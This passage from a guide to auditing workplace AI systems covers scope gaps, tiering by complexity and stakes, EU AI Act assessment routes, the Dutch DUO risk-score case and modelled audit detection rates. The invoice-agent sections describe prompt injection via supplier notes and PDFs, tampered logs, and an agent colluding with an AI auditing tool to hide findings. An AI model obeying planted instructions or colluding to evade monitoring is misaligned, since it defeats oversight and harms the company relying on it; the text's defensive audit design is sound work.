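A sentence such as "the scope was limited to available information" is true of every audit and gives the reader nothing to act on. The report should list the gaps one by one. For the invoice agent, an honest list might look like this:

- The auditor did not see the vendor's instructions or safeguards. The vendor refused on 3 September and cited trade secrets.
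- Nobody asked for the model's weights or training data, because the vendor rents the model and does not hold them.
- The vendor's SOC 2 report excludes the model provider and the cloud host. The auditor has no evidence about either company's controls.
- The tests took place between 7 and 18 September, on a version that the vendor called 4.1. The auditor could not confirm the version independently.
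- The auditor planted 40 hostile invoices. The result does not cover other kinds of attack.

A gap should make the reader more suspicious if the vendor refused a request than if nobody made one. The manufacturer can fix the second kind of gap by making the request at its next meeting with the vendor.

The report also needs to state how each gap affects the conclusion. Accountants give a qualified conclusion when a gap affects one part of the subject, and a disclaimer, which means no conclusion, when it could undermine the whole. American rules have been less flexible for reviews, which give limited assurance. A 2025 proposal, described in the Journal of Accountancy, would allow either option in a review with a limited scope. If adopted, it would apply to reports dated on or after 15 December 2026.

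The same gap can prevent the auditor from answering one of the board's questions without affecting the answer to another. The auditor can conclude that the agent matched June's invoices correctly without seeing the vendor's instructions, because the auditor has matched them again from the original documents. The auditor can also report which planted invoices succeeded in steering the agent, with the qualification that outsiders might succeed with attacks nobody tried. If the vendor keeps the only copy of the record of exceptions and could have edited it, the report should say that the auditor cannot determine whether that record is complete.

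## Which audit suits which level of complexity

Auditing the invoice agent requires hand-matched samples, planted invoices, copied logs and new contract terms. Most AI systems in an office need much less, and a company that audited them all this thoroughly would run out of auditors before it reached the important ones. It therefore has to sort its systems, and complexity is the obvious criterion.

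### Five things to count

People can argue for a long time about whether a system is "complex", so it is better to count things. Ghanem and Al-Bander take four features from earlier research on AI agents: how loosely people have specified the objective, how directly the system affects the world, how far ahead it plans and how strongly it pursues a goal. A buyer can't easily observe how strongly a system pursues a goal, but can check the other three. Two more features make an audit harder, namely the number of suppliers and the rate of change. An organisation can therefore ask:

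- How loosely is the goal specified? Two people can each work out the right output for 20 typical cases. If they often disagree, the auditor doesn't have usable criteria yet.
- How directly does the system act? The organisation lists everything the system can do before a person approves it. If it can pay suppliers or delete files, the auditor needs a safe copy to test.
- How many steps does it take between human checks? With one step, the auditor compares an input with an output. With 30, the auditor needs a log of the steps in between to find out where things went wrong.
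- How many companies supply it? Each of them holds some of the evidence, and faults can arise where their products connect.
- How often does it change? The organisation counts last year's changes to the model, instructions, connectors and settings.

Adding these features up into a score would be a mistake, because an audit that can handle all but one of them may still be inadequate. An annual audit of a system that does one simple thing but changes every week will soon be out of date.

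AI systems with several suppliers are especially awkward to audit. The audits of connected AI systems that Davis and colleagues reviewed usually examined either the original model or its later use. The companies that supplied the model and those that used it rarely worked together to trace a fault through the whole supply chain.

For systems that change often, Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a "material-model-change trigger" for US government agencies. The trigger would define when an update alters a system so much that the agency has in effect amended the rule the system applies and must go through a new procedure. A company could write its own trigger, such as any new model version or any change that alters more than 1% of decisions on a fixed set of test cases.

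Ghanem and Al-Bander rate an invoice-matching agent high on all four of their features. That seems a little too high for the manufacturer's agent, which routinely reads an invoice, looks up two records and makes a decision. But it acts without approval, several companies supply it, and its instructions probably don't cover every odd freight charge or partial delivery.

### A simple score and a complicated filing clerk

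Complexity is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk score to help choose which students to check for misuse of college grants. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the score was based on the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. It was simple enough to work out on paper. The score was higher for vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents, and as a result it singled out students with a non-European migration background more often.

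The score covered more than 350,000 students, and the discrimination went unnoticed for over ten years. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

According to DutchNews.nl (2024), fraud investigators decided whether to check the students the score picked out. That makes the system much like Ghanem and Al-Bander's example of low complexity, a classifier that scores applications for a person who makes the decision. They say such a system "needs no more than a conventional model audit". This may be true of the audit method, but it is poor guidance on how seriously to take the audit.

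Now suppose the manufacturer has an agent whose only instruction is to keep the folders on the shared drive in order. It renames files, merges duplicates and archives old drafts hundreds of times a night without asking anyone. Four companies supply it, and it changes every month. It is at least as complex as the invoice agent, but if it misfiles a document, someone spends ten minutes looking for it.

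That holds only while staff can undo everything the agent does and it has no access to anything sensitive. If somebody connects it to email, a malicious instruction in a supplier's PDF could make it send out price lists. An auditor should therefore judge the stakes by what the agent can do rather than by what the company bought it for.

The stakes should determine whether to audit at all, how independent the auditor must be and how much assurance the board needs. Complexity should determine what evidence the auditor collects and how often. The US government already identifies high-stakes uses separately. Caputo reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI and designated 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact.

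### Where the law has already chosen

For some systems, the law determines who carries out the assessment, largely regardless of their complexity. Under the EU AI Act, the provider, usually the vendor, is responsible for the conformity assessment required for high-risk systems. *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, provides two procedures for the sensitive uses in Annex III.

Under internal control, the provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and checks its own design process, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. Under the other procedure, a notified body (an outside assessor designated by a member state) examines the quality system and the documentation. The European Commission's *Annex VII* also requires this body to keep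 the quality system under surveillance afterwards.

The type of use determines which procedure applies:

- For biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions, the provider may choose either procedure if it has fully applied the official European standards. If those standards do not exist, or it has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body.
- For the other uses in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, the provider uses internal control, with no notified body.
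- For AI in products such as machinery or medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the law for that product. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that a manufacturer need not choose an outside assessment merely because a product contains a high-risk AI safety component.

A tool that transcribes customers' calls is not normally high-risk. If the vendor adds a feature that infers callers' emotions from their voices, the tool becomes a biometric system and may need assessment by a notified body. Oddly, the invoice agent needs no conformity assessment, even though it is far more complex.

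A benefits score would fall under internal control. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) classes a system that matches applicants with social benefits as high-risk under Annex III, because it can influence who receives or loses support. If a score like DUO's counted as high-risk AI on the same grounds, DUO would have assessed it itself, because it developed the score. The Act might not apply to a score this simple, since its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

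European standards are also late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the omnibus, cites this delay as one reason the rules have been more burdensome than expected. If the standards are still missing when the duties begin, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. The Commission may later require notified bodies for the other uses in Annex III, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough of them.

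Ghanem and Al-Bander read Article 43 as a choice between internal control, which they put at grade 1 for control of the auditor, and a notified body, which they put at grade 3. Both grades look too high. Internal control does not require a separate team, so the developers could check their own work, which would be grade 0. Grade 3 is for auditors that somebody other than the provider appoints and pays, whereas the provider may generally choose its notified body. The notified body has legal duties that an ordinary consultancy lacks, but its position is otherwise close to grade 2.

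A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset do not count. The assessment does not show how the system performs on the user organisation's own cases, so the organisation still has to choose an audit for itself.

### A transcription tool

Suppose the manufacturer uses an AI tool to type up its internal meetings. The goal is clear, and the tool works in one step and takes no action based on the text. Its model may change without notice. If it gets a sentence wrong, someone who was at the meeting will probably notice.

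One internal auditor can do this audit in two or three days, or a reviewer from another department if there is no internal audit function. The mandate can be a page signed by a director who doesn't run the tool. The reviewer picks 20 recordings with different speakers, has a person type up three minutes of each, and calculates the word error rate:

(substituted words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

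An hour of speech is about 9,000 words. If the tool substitutes 360 words, drops 90 and adds 90, the error rate is 540 ÷ 9,000, or 6%. This average can hide a rate of 4% for most speakers and 20% for two colleagues with strong accents, so the reviewer should list the rates by speaker. The reviewer should also read the errors, because a dropped "um" is harmless but a dropped "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Twenty speakers are too few to show how well the tool handles accents in general.

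The reviewer also checks who can open the transcripts and what the contract says about recordings. These checks do not establish whether the vendor deletes the recordings or how accurate next month's version will be, but the company can accept that uncertainty. If managers start using the transcripts as evidence in disciplinary hearings, the stakes rise even though the tool is the same. The company should then keep the recordings and let the employee contest the transcript.

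### A credit score that a human reviews

A consumer lender buys a score that estimates whether an applicant will repay, and a loan officer makes the decision. The score has a clear target, is produced in one step and changes perhaps once a year. The stakes are much higher than for the transcription tool, because a wrong refusal can leave somebody without a car or a flat, and the applicant may never learn the reason.

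Internal audit and an outside assessor should share this work. The board gives internal audit its mandate and engages the assessor, and the vendor contract must allow access to documentation and test results. The lender keeps the inputs, the score, the model version and the final decision for every application, so it depends little on the vendor's log.

The assessor compares past scores with actual repayments and compares refusals across groups. But the lender may not know applicants' ethnicity. The EU's omnibus lets providers and deployers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect bias, subject to safeguards, one of which is that no other party may have access to the data. Read strictly, this could keep the data from an outside assessor. The assessor would then have to send the lender's staff the calculations to run and receive only totals.

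Internal audit examines the human review. Suppose the score recommends refusing 600 of 2,000 applications, and officers overrule it six times. Either the score is almost always right or the officers don't really check it. To find out which, the auditor can give them 40 closed files with some of the scores swapped. If they follow a clearly wrong score nearly every time, the lender's decisions are in effect automated, even though officers sign them.

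Human review can also add faults that an audit of the score alone could not find. Among Dutch students with low risk scores, those of non-European descent still received more visits from inspectors, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

Nobody can observe whether the people the lender refused would have repaid. The lender could approve a small random share of those who narrowly missed the threshold and see whether they repay. This costs some money and provides no evidence about applicants far below the threshold.

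The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, tailors a bank's checks on its models to their risk and to the size and complexity of the bank's operations. The guidance is not enforceable. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that it also excludes generative and agentic AI. It therefore covers a credit-scoring model but would not cover an AI agent that took over a loan officer's work.

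### The invoice agent, with numbers

Ghanem and Al-Bander have modelled how likely different audits are to find what an invoice agent missed. They consider four faults:

- An instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress an exception.
- A duplicate invoice gets through with altered payee details.
- Someone rewrites the log of exceptions afterwards.
- The agent and an AI auditing tool secretly coordinate to hide a finding.

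The estimate for each fault is the chance that the auditing tool catches it times the chance that the auditor then reports it, or zero if the evidence could not have preserved any trace. A tool from the agent's own model family catches 9.9% of what the agent missed. A combination of different vendors' models and a program with fixed rules catches 85.9%, or 100% of duplicates. An internal team reports 60% of what the tool catches, an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90%, and a regulator's auditor reports everything. An ordinary vendor log is enough for the hidden instruction and the duplicate, but the other two faults require a tamper-evident log.

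An internal team with the best tools and records therefore has about a 51.6% chance (0.6 × 85.9%) of exposing a hidden instruction. The last column gives the lowest figure in each row, because someone who wants to cheat will pick the fault the audit is least likely to find.

| Who audits, with which tools and records | Hidden instruction | Altered duplicate | Rewritten log | Secret coordination | Worst case |
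|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, vendor logs | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Outside firm, another vendor's model, tamper-evident logs | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90% | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| Internal team, different components, attested records | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
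| Outside firm, different components, attested records | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different components, attested records | 85.9% | 100% | 100% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, different components, vendor logs | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these rates from values they chose rather than measured, and they warn against quoting the results as detection rates for real systems. The model also leaves out false alarms and anything the human auditors find themselves. An internal team that matches 300 invoices by hand might well catch the duplicate, but the table doesn't include that.

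Some conclusions hold when the assumed values change. The zeros for auditors who rely on vendor logs follow from the assumption that a rewritten log leaves no trace, so they stay the same whatever the reporting or catch rates. The outside firm with different components and attested records also stays well ahead of the internal team with vendor logs. Under a less favourable assumption about the firm's tools, its worst case falls from 77.3% to 45.8%, but the internal team's remains 0%.

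The ranking of the audits in between is less secure. It holds for agent miss rates from 2% to 30%, but not if the differences between shared and separate components are half as large as assumed. They could easily be that small, since Kohli found that models from the same company agreed in their errors only slightly more than models from different companies.

Hardware attestation adds no protection against these four faults beyond what a tamper-evident log provides. It matters only if the vendor might invent records from the start. If that is a serious worry, the worst case falls to zero for every audit in the table that lacks attested records.

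This suggests that the manufacturer should first get its own protected copy of the log, then write the short matching program, and only then pay for an outside firm. The outside firm is still worth hiring because the hostile invoices need a specialist. Internal audit can lead the work under the board's mandate if the vendor's contract permits the tests.

| | Transcription tool | Credit score with human review | Invoice agent |
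|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Low, apart from unannounced changes | Low | High |
| Stakes | Low for internal meetings | High for applicants | High for the company, moderate for suppliers |
| Sufficient route | Internal audit or an independent reviewer | Internal audit and an outside assessor | Internal audit, log verification and an outside security tester |
| Who holds the mandate | The reviewer, from a director who doesn't run the tool | Internal audit and the assessor, both from the board | Internal audit, from the board; the tester, by contract and with the vendor's permission |
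| Evidence needed | 20 recordings, typed up by hand | Repayments, refusals by group, test files for loan officers | Rematched invoices, planted cases, a protected copy of the log, staff records |
| What stays unknown | What the vendor does with recordings | Whether refused applicants would have repaid | The vendor's instructions, attacks nobody tried, anything lost before the log was copied |
| When to repeat | Every year or two, or when the use changes | Yearly, and when the score changes | Yearly, with a shorter test after each material change |

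### Does sorting excuse small firms and quiet harms?

Any system of tiers gives someone a reason to do less. A critic could point out that DUO's score would have landed in the lowest tier for complexity, and that judging the stakes separately might not have helped. Harm tends to get a low rating when nobody notices it, and an official would have seen three facts that looked neutral, a human decision and, at worst, an inspector at the door.

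This objection is largely right, because each student saw only their own inspection and no single complaint would have revealed the pattern. But the pattern was visible in the court cases. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that 98% of court cases against DUO about reclaimed grants involved students with a migration background, and that students won one case in four. Someone with a list of the cases could quickly have become suspicious. The minister called it worrying that nobody had evaluated the process for so long.

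An organisation can guard against this in a few ways. Somebody outside the project should rate the stakes, using the record of complaints, appeals and court cases. Any system that sorts people, however simple, should have its results compared between groups. And the auditor should pick some low-tier systems at random each year for a full audit. If the auditor picks three out of 60 each year, a given system has about a 40% chance of an audit within ten years. That chance is modest, but it means no manager can be sure of avoiding an audit.

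Comparing groups is hard without data on who belongs to which. Holstege and colleagues tested software that looks for affected groups without such data. It starts with everyone in one group and repeatedly splits the group in which the outcome varies most. It then checks whether the worst-affected group really differs from the rest in data not used for the splitting. On DUO's records it singled out students who were more often in vocational education, lived near their parents and were aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. This closely matches DUO's own rule. The auditors needed the national statistics office's figures on migration background to recognise the pattern as discrimination.

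People often confuse an organisation's size with the complexity of its AI system. The American guidance is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but an applicant wrongly refused by a small lender is no better off than one wrongly refused by a large bank. The EU's omnibus lets smaller providers simplify their documentation and adapt their quality management to their size, but still requires the degree of rigour that compliance demands. This is the right principle, because a small firm's system must be as safe as a large firm's even if its documentation is shorter.

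Auditing is a burden for small user organisations, because a sample of 300 invoices takes as long to check in a firm of 40 people as in one of 4,000. However, a firm that receives 200 invoices a month can check all of them with the matching program. It can't afford the specialist who plants hostile invoices, but several customers of the same vendor could share that cost, as banks do with pooled audits.

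### Combining routes and relying on other auditors

Two of the three systems need more than one auditor, and someone has to be in charge. Nearly two thirds of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed describe joint audits, with an average of three roles sharing the work, but they often don't specify who leads or who is responsible for the result. Ghanem and Al-Bander require the audit opinion to be signed by a named person who has the authority to withhold it. AI tools may collect evidence but may not issue the conclusion.

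Splitting the audit leaves gaps between its parts. For example, both the security tester and internal audit could miss the late warehouse connector. One person should therefore follow at least a few test invoices from the supplier's email to the bank.

The lead auditor doesn't have to repeat everything the others did. The Institute of Internal Auditors lets internal auditors rely on other people's work, but they must document their reasons and remain responsible for their own conclusions. In practice, reliance is reasonable under these conditions:

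- The other auditor examined the same system and version, over a period that still matters, against criteria that fit the question. A report on the vendor's access controls is no basis for a conclusion about duplicates.
- The other auditor is competent and independent of whoever did the work in question.
- The lead auditor can see the working papers and repeat part of the work. If internal audit matched 300 invoices and got 15 of them wrong, an outsider who repeats 60 at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes.
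- The other auditor can explain how well its tools work. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by Britain's audit regulator, which found that none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality.

Reliance can also make one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose an accountancy firm checks 25 software changes for the vendor's SOC 2 report. The manufacturer's internal auditor relies on the report, an outside assessor relies on the internal auditor, and an insurer relies on the assessor. Four organisations have accepted the vendor's change controls, all on the evidence of the same 25 changes.

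A second auditor adds most when it brings evidence that the first one lacked. In the Netherlands, journalists first reported the pattern in DUO's checks, and PwC, commissioned by the minister, then confirmed it. At that stage, people had no firm figures on students' migration background and worked from surnames and estimates. When the statistics office gave its data to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, the disparities proved worse than anyone had reported.
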